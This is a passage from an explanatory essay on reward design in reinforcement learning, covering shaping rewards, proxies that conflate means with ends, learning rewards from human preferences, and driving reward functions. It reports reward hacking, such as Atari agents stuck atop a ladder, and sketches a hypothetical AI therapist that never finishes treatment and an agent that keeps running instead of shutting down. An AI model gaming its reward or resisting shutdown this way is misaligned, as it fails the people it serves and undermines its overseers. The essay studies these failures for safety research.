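The game's designers, not OpenAI, had added the targets, which were meant for human players rather than to speed up learning. People already want to win the race and treat the targets as an extra. The agent had no prior goal of winning, so the targets were all it had to pursue.

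Designers who notice this sort of problem can try to block it with special rules. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that moves through a city from one street-level photograph to the next. The agent reaches its goal when it comes within 100 metres of it. To help it learn, the researchers added early rewards that began at 200 metres. At 150 metres, the early reward was half the reward for reaching the goal. To stop the agent from lingering to collect these rewards, they gave the early reward only once at each location, and only when the agent was getting closer.

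These rules prevent endless circling, but they still slightly reward detours. Suppose the photographs are 10 metres apart. A direct approach passes locations at 190, 180, 170 metres and so on, and collects 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9 = 4.5 times the goal reward before it arrives. A less direct route that keeps getting closer passes more locations and collects more. The researchers acknowledge that a longer path could earn slightly more, and they exclude the early rewards from their reported results.

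### Rewards that cancel out

There is a general way to add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start by giving every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. For a bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises as the bicycle gets closer. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

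F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem holds that the best policies with this added reward are exactly the best policies without it, whatever potential the designer chooses.

To see why, follow an episode through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to its final state s_T. The added rewards, discounted in the usual way, come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

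The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, this is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If episodes never end, the result still holds as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards 0. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, since all returns shift equally.

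Klassen illustrates the theorem with a bicycle that has four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each step between positions gives −1, the final step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Going directly to the goal earns −3 + 100 = 97. If the designer adds 3 for each step to the right, a step right earns 2 and a step left still loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, earning 1 per round trip.

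With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a step right still earns 2, but a step left loses 4. A round trip now loses 2, as it did before the designer added rewards for progress. The agent still gets the same bonus for stepping right, but it loses that bonus when it steps back.

A quick test of a shaping reward is to add it up over a loop that returns to the same state. Without discounting, the total must be zero if the reward comes from a potential. The bicycle earned 100 on each lap of its circle, and the boat earned the reward for three targets on each lap, so neither reward could have come from a potential.

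A newer robot passes this part of the test. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward for direction equal to 1.5 times the cosine of the angle between the bicycle's motion and the direction of the goal.

Riding straight toward the goal earns 1.5 per step and riding directly away loses 1.5, so a lap at a steady speed far from the goal earns a total of about zero.

Ng and colleagues also prove that if an added reward doesn't have the potential form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best, though that may not be the designer's environment. The crystal agent's dense reward doesn't have this form, because it divides each reward for progress by the square root of the step number, which makes early progress worth more than later progress. If the target is 40 degrees away, turning 10 degrees towards it on the first step earns 25 and turning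 back on the second loses 17.7, a net gain of 7.3. This gain shrinks with each repetition, so swinging back and forth for the whole episode would earn less than 20, while going straight to the target earns about 170.

### The queen sacrifice again

In the earlier chess example, a queen sacrifice wins 90 per cent of the time and a quiet move wins 60 per cent. A bonus of 0.1 per pawn's worth of material made the agent choose the quiet move. Now let the potential be 0.1 times White's material lead during the game and 0 once the game is over, with no discounting. Material is level at the start.

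| | Sacrifice | Quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for the result | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Added reward when the queen goes | −0.90 | 0 |
| Added reward when the game ends | +0.90 | 0 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The agent chooses the sacrifice again, and would do so for a bonus of any size, because of the third row. The original bonus was already a difference in potential at every move, since it added 0.1 for each pawn's worth won and subtracted 0.1 for each one lost. Its only fault was that the agent kept the accumulated bonus when the game ended. Setting the final potential to 0 also fixes the case where the agent gets 21 pawns' worth ahead and walks into checkmate, because the agent has to give back its 2.1 and is left with −1.

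Chess requires this care with the final potential because games end with different amounts of material on the board. In Klassen's example, the goal's potential of 9 does no harm because every route ends at the goal and gains the same 9.

The theorem allows any potential, but a good one makes learning much easier. The ideal potential is the value of each position under best play. The position before the sacrifice is then worth 0.8, because the best move has an expected result of 0.8. The sacrifice earns an added reward of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, while the quiet move immediately earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so a program that looked only one move ahead would choose correctly. Nobody has this function for chess, and an agent that had it wouldn't need training.

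An estimate can still help. Ng and colleagues tested a grid on which an agent has to walk from one corner to the opposite one, losing 1 per step. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the total reward the agent will receive on the way. In a second version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Both kinds of potential substantially reduced learning time. The flags resemble the boat's targets, except that a collected flag stays collected, so an agent can't be rewarded twice for the same progress.

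Using material as a potential has much the same effect as putting prior knowledge in the initial value estimates, as Sutton and Barto advise. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard learning algorithms, an agent that receives these added rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its estimates. Experience can therefore correct a bad potential, just as it can correct a bad initial estimate.

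### A faulty reward stays faulty

The theorem implies that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged even when the designer's original reward is wrong. Suppose OpenAI had kept the CoastRunners score as the reward and added a potential that rose as the boat moved along the course. The added reward might have helped the agent explore the course, but the best policy would still have been to circle in the lagoon, because that was the best policy for the score. To make racing the best policy, OpenAI would have had to change the score itself.

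For the same reason, a potential can't supply a goal that the designer forgot. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot whose reward omits the kitchen adds a potential of 1 for a clean kitchen. The robot gains 1 when it cleans the kitchen and loses 1 when the episode ends, so it has no more reason to clean the kitchen than before. An owner who wants a clean kitchen has to make a change that the theorem doesn't cover and get that change right.

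This limitation hardly matters in chess, because the reward for winning is already correct. Outside games, designers often use shaping and correct a reward at the same time, and they may not know which terms serve which purpose. For example, they might penalize jerky steering because passengers dislike it or because smooth steering is easier to learn. The penalty should cancel out by the end of the episode if it is only a learning aid, but not if it reflects what passengers want.

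Also, the theorem guarantees only that the best possible policy stays unchanged, which is of limited use because a real agent may never find that policy.

### Rewards for limited learners

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto argue in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) that a limited agent can do better with a reward that differs from its designer's goal. They distinguish the reward the agent learns from and the measure the designer judges it by, which they call *fitness* by analogy with evolution. The best reward is the one that leads the agent to the highest fitness over its lifetime. An agent with unlimited time and computing power could use fitness itself as the reward, but for other agents the best reward has to be found by experiment.

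One of their experiments puts a simulated animal on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. Its fitness is the amount of time it spends not hungry. Thirst doesn't count towards fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat. The researchers searched through many reward functions by letting agents live out a lifetime with each. The best ones depended on both hunger and thirst, and agents trained on them ended up better fed than agents rewarded only for being fed.

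The reward for drinking saved these agents time, because they had a limited lifetime in which to discover that drinking helped them eat. It was useful even though drinking is only a means of eating, which makes the reward similar to the mistaken reward for captures in the chess example. A bonus for captures might also help a beginner's chess program if it is so weak that it would otherwise leave its queen where the opponent could take it.

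I think the argument is right as far as it goes, but it makes the reward depend on the learner's weaknesses.

A bonus that teaches a weak chess program to keep its queen will later stop a stronger version from sacrificing the queen to win. Anyone who improves the program or trains it for longer has to check whether the reward still suits it.

### Tuning by trial and error

Designers usually try a reward, watch what the agent does and adjust the numbers, rather than searching as systematically as Singh, Lewis and Barto did. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects entries to a competition in which a simulated skeleton with an artificial leg had to walk at a requested speed. One team found that its agents stood still because the original penalty for not moving was so low. The team multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, so that standing still earned −2 per step and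 moving at the right speed earned 10. It then added penalties for straight knees, crossed legs, and feet or hips that pointed the wrong way. It had also tried rewarding good posture, but the agent pursued those rewards instead of walking.

Robot bicycles need similar adjustments. *CycleRL* (2026) describes a reward for every moment the bicycle stays up, with larger weights on matching the requested speed and direction so that the agent doesn't settle for standing still. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* instead gives more weight to staying up, with a reward of 10 per step, compared with at most 7.5 for position and direction combined. It also penalizes abrupt changes of action, and the weight of this penalty rises a hundredfold after 5,000 rounds of training. Both sets of numbers may suit their robots, but neither follows from a statement of the robot's purpose.

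Serena Booth and colleagues studied this way of working in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using the same world of food and water. They compared many reward functions across different learning algorithms and settings, and found that a reward that worked well with one could work badly with another. They then asked people experienced in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the task, and found the same problem, because the participants had tuned their rewards to the algorithm they were using.

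Many participants also chose each reward by judging how good a situation was on its own, such as being hungry but not thirsty. An agent maximises its total reward, so numbers that look sensible can specify the wrong task. Suppose a designer ranks the situations reasonably, giving 1 per step for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. A typical trip takes 5 steps from the water to the food, allows 10 steps of eating before thirst sets in, and takes 5 thirsty steps back. It earns 5 × 0.8 + 10 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 14 over 20 steps, or 0.7 per step. An agent earns more, 0.8 per step, if it stays by the water and keeps drinking without ever eating.

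With a reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise, the round trip earns 0.5 per step and staying by the water earns nothing. The simpler reward is harder to learn from, but it ranks the two policies correctly.

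## Treating means as ends

The agent stays by the water because its designer rewards a means, being ready to eat, almost as highly as the end, eating. A much smaller reward for a means can have the same effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a task in which the proxy reward for the goal is 20 times the reward for the step before it, and the agent still never goes on to the goal.

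The fault in such a proxy is conflation, and Marklund and colleagues give it an exact definition. Let r be the true reward, V the value of each state under the best policy, and r̂ ("r-hat") the proxy. The proxy conflates reward and value if

r̂(s) = (1 − β) r(s) + β V(s)

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. They call β the *degree of conflation*. At β = 0 the proxy would be the true reward, and at β = 1 it is the value function. Multiplying the proxy by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't affect β, because neither changes which policy has the highest average reward.

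Being a queen up in chess has a reward of 0 and a value of about 0.93. With β at 0.1, the proxy gives 0.093 for every move on which White is still a queen up and 1 for checkmate, so eleven idle moves earn more than the win. The best policy under this proxy would delay checkmate for as long as the rules on draws allow and then deliver it. In a task without such rules, the agent might never finish.

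### Three states

Marklund and colleagues' example has three states and never ends. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can try to move to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. The agent can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely or move on to the goal, which has a large reward, M. From the goal it always returns to the common state.

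Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. Leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so a full round lasts an average of 102 steps and earns −1 + 20 = 19. The agent can therefore average at most 19/102, or about 0.19, per step. It does worst if it enters the intermediate state and stays there, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy gives 1 in the intermediate state instead of −1. A full round earns 21 on the proxy, or 0.21 per step, while waiting in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy will wait there forever and get the worst possible true reward. The goal is still worth 20 times as much per visit, but the agent can visit it only once in 102 steps. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 in the intermediate state is enough to keep the agent there.

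The degree of conflation this takes depends on the values of the states. In a task that never ends, a state's value can be measured by how much more reward the agent eventually collects by starting there instead of in the common state. Starting at the goal is worth 19.8, the reward of 20 minus the 0.19 that the agent earns on an average step anyway. Starting in the intermediate state is worth 18.6, because the agent first loses 1 and uses another step. Mixing these values with the true rewards gives the following averages per step.

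| Degree of conflation β | Proxy reward for waiting | Proxy reward for full rounds | Agent's choice | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.19 | full rounds | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | full rounds | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.20 | waiting | −1 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.21 | waiting | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 0.38 | waiting | −1 |

The conflation does no harm until β reaches about 0.061, above which the agent does as badly as possible. A designer who tested a proxy with β at 0.05 would see perfect behaviour and have no warning of how close the agent was to the worst outcome. In chess, by contrast, a smaller bonus for captured material leads to fewer bad decisions.

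The critical β is roughly 1/M + ε, so it falls as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to reach. With M at 1,000 and ε at 0.001, it is 0.002. The main theorem generalizes this by showing that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximizes the proxy earns a true reward of −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof, in an extended version of the paper (2025), requires M to be above 9/β² and ε below β/3. For a β of 0.1, that means an M above 900, although the table shows that 20 can be enough.

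The amount of conflation that Marklund and colleagues call "slight" is slight only compared with the reward at the goal. The value of the intermediate state grows with M, so a tenth of it adds almost 2 to a state whose true reward is −1, which is a large change for that state.

### What makes a task vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make their example so sensitive. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Other states have a high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them as often as it likes, much as the bicycle could keep circling and the boat could keep hitting its targets.

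Changing the example shows that both properties matter. If the agent leaves the common state on half its attempts instead of one in a hundred, a full round takes 4 steps. It then earns 21/4 = 5.25 per step on the faulty proxy, much more than the 1 it earns by waiting, so the fault does no harm. The fault also does no harm if the agent has to move from the intermediate state to the goal after one step.

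The agent also has to be patient, because the theorem is about average reward over unlimited time. With a discount factor of 0.95, the faulty proxy gives waiting a value of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 and moving on a value of about 23, so the agent moves on. With a factor of 0.99, the values are 100 and about 41, so the agent waits. Making an agent more far-sighted is usually an improvement, but it could therefore trigger a failure that the reward function already allowed.

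### The level of value and changes in value

Using value as a shaping potential is harmless because it rewards the agent for changes in value, whereas a proxy that conflates means with ends rewards the agent for the level of value at every step.

In the three-state example, a potential equal to value adds 18.6 when the agent enters the intermediate state and 1.2 when it moves on to the goal. It subtracts 19.8 when the agent returns to the common state, so a full round adds nothing. Waiting in the intermediate state also adds nothing because the value doesn't change, so the agent still loses 1 per step. If the value function itself were the reward, the agent would earn 18.6 for every step it waited there.

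### Learning the fault from people's choices

A designer who avoids rewarding means by hand might still end up with a proxy that conflates means and ends, because developers often train reward functions on human judgments. In the method that *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) made popular, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function that accounts for these choices, and the agent trains on that function. Nobody has to write the goal down, and in some tasks people find it easier to compare clips than to score them.

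The method needs a model of how people choose. The standard one assumes that the probability of choosing clip A over clip B is

P(A over B) = σ(R_A − R_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and R_A and R_B are the total rewards within each clip. If the totals are equal, people should choose each clip half the time. If A's total is higher by 1, they should choose it 73 per cent of the time.

Suppose two clips start from the same chess position. In one, White captures the queen, and in the other, White makes a quiet move and the material stays level. Neither clip contains a checkmate, so both have a total reward of 0 and the standard model predicts an even split. But someone who wants White to win will tend to choose the capture, because it makes a win likely. If the choice depends on the difference in value, which is 0.93, they will choose it σ(0.93) = 72 per cent of the time. The model can fit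 this figure only by making the reward for being a queen up 0.93 higher than the reward for being level. It then rewards material, although the person cares only about winning.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same state, that people choose according to reward plus expected future reward, and that there is unlimited data linking all the states. The standard method then learns the value function up to a constant, which means β is 1. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, this traps the agent whenever M is above 1.01. The agent loses 1 on the way to the goal, so the goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1. The agent is therefore trapped in almost every version of the example in which it has a reason to seek the goal.

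Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so the function learned from them mixes reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure with longer clips, but their theorem on learning covers only single steps.

### Do people look ahead?

The argument depends on people judging clips by what they lead to. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example where judging them any other way would be strange. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the first.

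To test this on real choices, researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. The reward is 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties along the way. Fifty people who understood the game made 1,812 choices between pairs of clips of the van. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

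Knox and colleagues proposed a model based on *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. It predicted people's choices slightly better than the standard model. Their results imply that the regret model typically gave a probability of 57 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 54 per cent for the standard model and 50 per cent for guessing. So people do look ahead, although neither model predicts their choices very well.

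The practical harm was also limited in this game. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with the whole set of choices, and with as little as a tenth of it. But this result makes the standard model look better than it is, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help that model. Without that batch, the standard model produced worse driving than a policy that moved at random.

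### The top of the ladder

The best-known case of an agent with a learned reward getting stuck on a means to its goal comes from Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without giving them the score. The agents first imitated an expert's play, then trained on a reward that a neural network had learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between 1.7-second clips.

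In one experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took a reward network from a successful run, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In the games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent's reward from the network rose sharply while its game score collapsed.

Marklund and colleagues describe what happened in two of these games, using videos that Ibarz and colleagues published. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, a suspect hides at a window and the player must jump up to catch him. The agent instead walked left and right below the window, sometimes jumping and missing. These misses suggest that the network also rewarded nearly catching the suspect, which Marklund and colleagues consider a separate fault from conflation.

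The ladder looks just like the intermediate state in their example, but it is weaker evidence for their account of people's choices than it seems, because people may not have made the comparisons behind it. In most of the experiments, a program compared clips by the true score within each one, so it couldn't have favored the ladder for leading to the key. The frozen networks apparently came from those runs, since Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs and had only one run of each kind with human labels.

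Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing. A comparison shows which of two clips was better but not which moment made it better. If a clip ends with the agent taking the key, the network may assign part of the reward to the frames just before, when the agent was on the ladder. The agent can then collect that part without taking the key. A learned reward can spread this way from an end to a means even if nobody looks ahead.

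Their results with human labels are less famous but fit the theory better. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Hitting the ball is a means of scoring, but under the learned reward it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In the games that required exploration, annotators preferred clips where the agent seemed to be heading in a promising direction. The researchers had hoped this would encourage exploration, but it produced what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. They had told the annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, so instructions alone don't seem to stop people from looking ahead.

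Human foresight wasn't always harmful. In Beamrider, human labels produced better play than the program's labels, probably because people were implicitly rewarding progress. Ordinary labelling mistakes also caused some of the poor results in Montezuma's Revenge.

Persistent reward hacking appeared only when the reward network was frozen. In the normal procedure, annotators kept supplying new comparisons during training, so they could mark down an exploit once the agent began to use it. This is a practical defence, but the annotator has to notice the exploit in a clip of under two seconds, and an agent waiting at the top of a ladder might seem to be doing well.

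### A therapist who never finishes

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. If developers learned a reward from professionals' choices between transcripts, that reward would probably favour sessions in which a patient resisted for a minute. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the AI might keep asking for one minute and never build up to a cure.

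This case is hypothetical and depends on how the developers set up the training. If the AI has a waiting list, it can cure one patient and start earning the same rewards with the next, so it loses nothing by finishing and gains whatever reward the cure brings. The problem arises only if each patient is a separate episode or if new patients are scarce.

The authors accept that a well-meaning company would fix this behaviour once it noticed, but they worry that the system might then settle on another intermediate step, which would need another fix. They also suggest that an agent whose final task is to shut itself down might keep running to collect rewards for preparing to shut down.

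Neither case is evidence that conflation causes such failures in practice. The theorem applies to one environment with three states, and the authors leave a more general result to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

A learned reward can reflect people's foresight without causing much harm, if people judge how well the agent acted instead of how good its situation is. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study what happens when people choose by regret but developers use the standard model. The learned function then approximates the *advantage*,

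A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best action always has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. In the three-state example, moving on from the intermediate state has an advantage of 0 and waiting there has an advantage of −1.19. An agent that receives the advantage as its reward therefore has no reason to wait.

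Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. It is the same reward a designer would get by shaping the true reward with value as the potential. They suggest this may explain why the standard method often works well despite its poor model of human choice.

A learned advantage has errors, though. If the best action in some state gets 0.01 instead of 0, and the agent can return to that state, it can loop and collect 0.01 each time. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has a reason to end the task as soon as possible, even if it should carry on. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials with simulated choices in 90 small grid worlds, comparing agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in 75 trials, and in 73 of them the sign of the best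 loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better.

This also helps explain why conflating reward and value need not cause trouble when developers train a chatbot on human preferences. According to Knox and colleagues, the usual method treats each reply as a complete task. The system gets one score per reply and doesn't add up scores over a conversation. It can't collect the reward repeatedly, so a reply that scores well because it will help later is simply a good reply. The distinction would matter if developers used the same learned function to train an agent over a long task, where the agent could collect the reward many times.

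### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a way to learn a reward from people who look ahead. They keep the standard formula for choice probabilities but score each clip by its *bootstrapped return*,

total reward within the clip + V(final state)

where V is now the future reward that the person expects, whether or not the person is right. The learning method fits both the reward function and V to the choices. The agent then trains on the reward function and ignores V.

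In the chess example, the method can now explain the 72 per cent preference for capturing the queen by giving the final position a high V and no reward. Clips that end in the same position can test this explanation. Suppose White is a queen up for ten moves in one clip and for only two in another. V is the same for both clips and cancels out. A person who cares only about winning has no preference, while a person who enjoys being a queen up will prefer the ten-move clip.

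Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two main assumptions. The person's preferences between complete futures must follow some reward function, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Given enough choices, any reward function and V that fit those choices will contain the person's real goals, even if the imagined futures are wrong.

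This tolerance of mistakes is the main advantage over a model based on regret. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid, but wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. That person may prefer a clip in which the robot goes left. If the robot knows that the grid doesn't wrap around and assumes that the person knows it too, a regret model will lead it to infer that something on the left is desirable. With the bootstrapped return, the mistake ends up in V and does no harm.

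They tested the method with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to go to one corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices from each to bring the typical error down to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. At the 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume for a human annotator, that many choices would take 20 hours.

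Learning was much slower when the researchers made the values larger, which is also when conflation is most dangerous. Using only clips that ended in the same state sped up learning, but in a complicated environment two clips may rarely end in the same state. The simulated people also chose exactly according to the model, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with real people.

An error of 0.1 may still be too large. On the same 0 to 1 scale, the true reward in the three-state example is 0 in the intermediate state and 1 at the goal. The agent gets stuck once the learned reward for the intermediate state exceeds 0.057. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult.

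## Writing down what people care about outside a game

A designer who could perfectly separate means from ends would still have to say what the ends are. Chess has only one end, but a self-driving car has to serve many, and they often conflict.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 review by Bradley Knox and four others, lists eight things a driving reward should measure: progress towards the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. To combine them into one number, the designer has to decide how to trade them off, such as how much fuel to burn to save a minute, or how many minutes of delay to accept to avoid one sudden stop.

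The right rates depend on whose interests count. A passenger who is late for a flight may want the car to cut through a residential street, but the people who live there may not want it to. The reviewers also mention taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and cyclists, and they expect the weights to differ between regions and even between two trips by the same car. A designer might therefore need many reward functions, or one that takes the circumstances as an input.

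### Arriving is not checkmate

Checkmate counts the same however the player reached it, and the rules of chess leave a program no illegal way to win. For a self-driving car, the equivalent seems to be arriving at its destination, but on the way the car can physically do most of the things its designer would object to. It could run a red light, scare its passengers and force a cyclist into the kerb, and still arrive.

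Trips that fall short of the destination also differ in ways that are hard to score. If the score is the share of the route covered, which is an obvious measure of progress, a car that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does a car that completes half its trips and refuses to start the rest. The reviewers would much rather commute in the second car, since being stranded halfway is usually worse than staying at home. Rewarding only arrival would separate the two cars, but it would also give the same 0 for leaving a passenger one street short as for leaving them beside a motorway. How bad it is to stop short also depends on facts the car is unlikely to have, such as whether a passenger going to a pharmacy needs urgent medicine or wants a snack.

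Other items on the list are just as hard to measure. The penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, hours lost in court and time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. They also leave out the harm to other people. A driver who brakes late can frighten passengers even if the car was never in danger. Asking passengers to rate every trip would be a nuisance, and their answers might be biased. The reviewers wonder whether checking if people use the service again would work better, but people may also come back because it is cheap.

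### What researchers wrote down

The review covers 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. The reviewers studied ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and devised eight sanity checks for finding flaws in a reward function.

The first check is for shaping that might change which policy is best. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that the designers thought would help, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, not changing lanes, or steering straight at all times. Each of these is sometimes bad driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The reviewers studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or showed that it left the best policy unchanged. In one of them, the researchers used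 a racing game and noticed that their cars took poor lines because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

The second check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of those nine, the car that crashed received more reward. This happens whenever the reward for half a trip, plus any penalty for standing still, is larger than the penalty for the collision.

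Ranking the two trips correctly isn't enough, because a reward can do that and still tolerate far too many crashes. The third check therefore finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average. Suppose a trip is 10 kilometres long, and the reward is 1 for each kilometre of progress and −100 for a collision. Staying parked earns 0, a successful trip earns 10, and a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95. If p is the probability of arriving safely, the break-even point is where

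10p − 95(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.905, or 9.5 successful trips for every crash. Those trips cover 95 kilometres and the one that ends in a crash covers 5, so the break-even rate is one crash every 100 kilometres. An agent that crashes any less often than that earns more by driving than by staying parked.

With a reward of 1 per kilometre and nothing for standing still, the break-even distance in kilometres equals the size of the penalty. A designer who wants at most one crash in 500,000 kilometres therefore needs a penalty of 500,000. A penalty of 100 is 5,000 times too small, though it may look severe beside a reward of 1.

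For comparison, the reviewers used police-reported crashes to estimate how far Americans of different ages drive per collision. They then multiplied the risk for 16- and 17-year-olds by 37 to roughly estimate the risk for drunk teenagers. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Under the strictest, an agent that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would still score higher by driving than by staying parked. Police reports miss many minor collisions, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. One of the nine rewards comes from the racing game paper, and the reviewers say it should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

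One reason to keep the penalty low during training is that a beginner crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn that staying still is best. *DriveMind* (2025) describes agents that barely moved after being trained with a penalty for collisions and no reward for progress. The reviewers accept the problem, but they object to solving it in the true reward, which shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or with a small penalty that rises to its proper value as the agent improves.

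The fourth check is whether trained agents have found a loophole, and the remaining four are warning signs. A reward may omit something that matters and so treat every level of it as equally good. It may count something twice, as when separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both include the damage to the car. The designer may have tuned it by trial and error, as did all eight groups who told the reviewers about their methods. Or the published description may be incomplete. Only one of the ten papers fully specified the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending an episode.

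### Driving rewards since the review

The papers in that review are now old, but later surveys describe many of the same habits. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms in more recent driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most papers added the terms together, several left out comfort, and none adjusted the reward to the driving context. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so scraping a bollard gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. The only framework they found for validating a reward function was the list of eight checks, which somebody has to apply by hand.

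*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, mentions a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also collect. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a penalty for distance from the centre of the lane, so a car loses reward by giving a cyclist extra room. It also has separate terms for speed and for distance gained since the last step, which are nearly the same thing. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes a reward with eleven terms, whose nonzero coefficients range from 0.000025 to 3.

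*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that developers now also use learned rewards for qualities that are hard to express as fixed rules. But they still have to weigh one quality against another. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) similarly criticizes rewards written by language models for still reducing many considerations to a single number.

### Contracts have gaps too

Some of the driving rewards were careless, but lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem in contracts for decades, and they don't expect careful drafting to solve it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would state what each party owes the other in every possible situation, and nobody writes one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens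 if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

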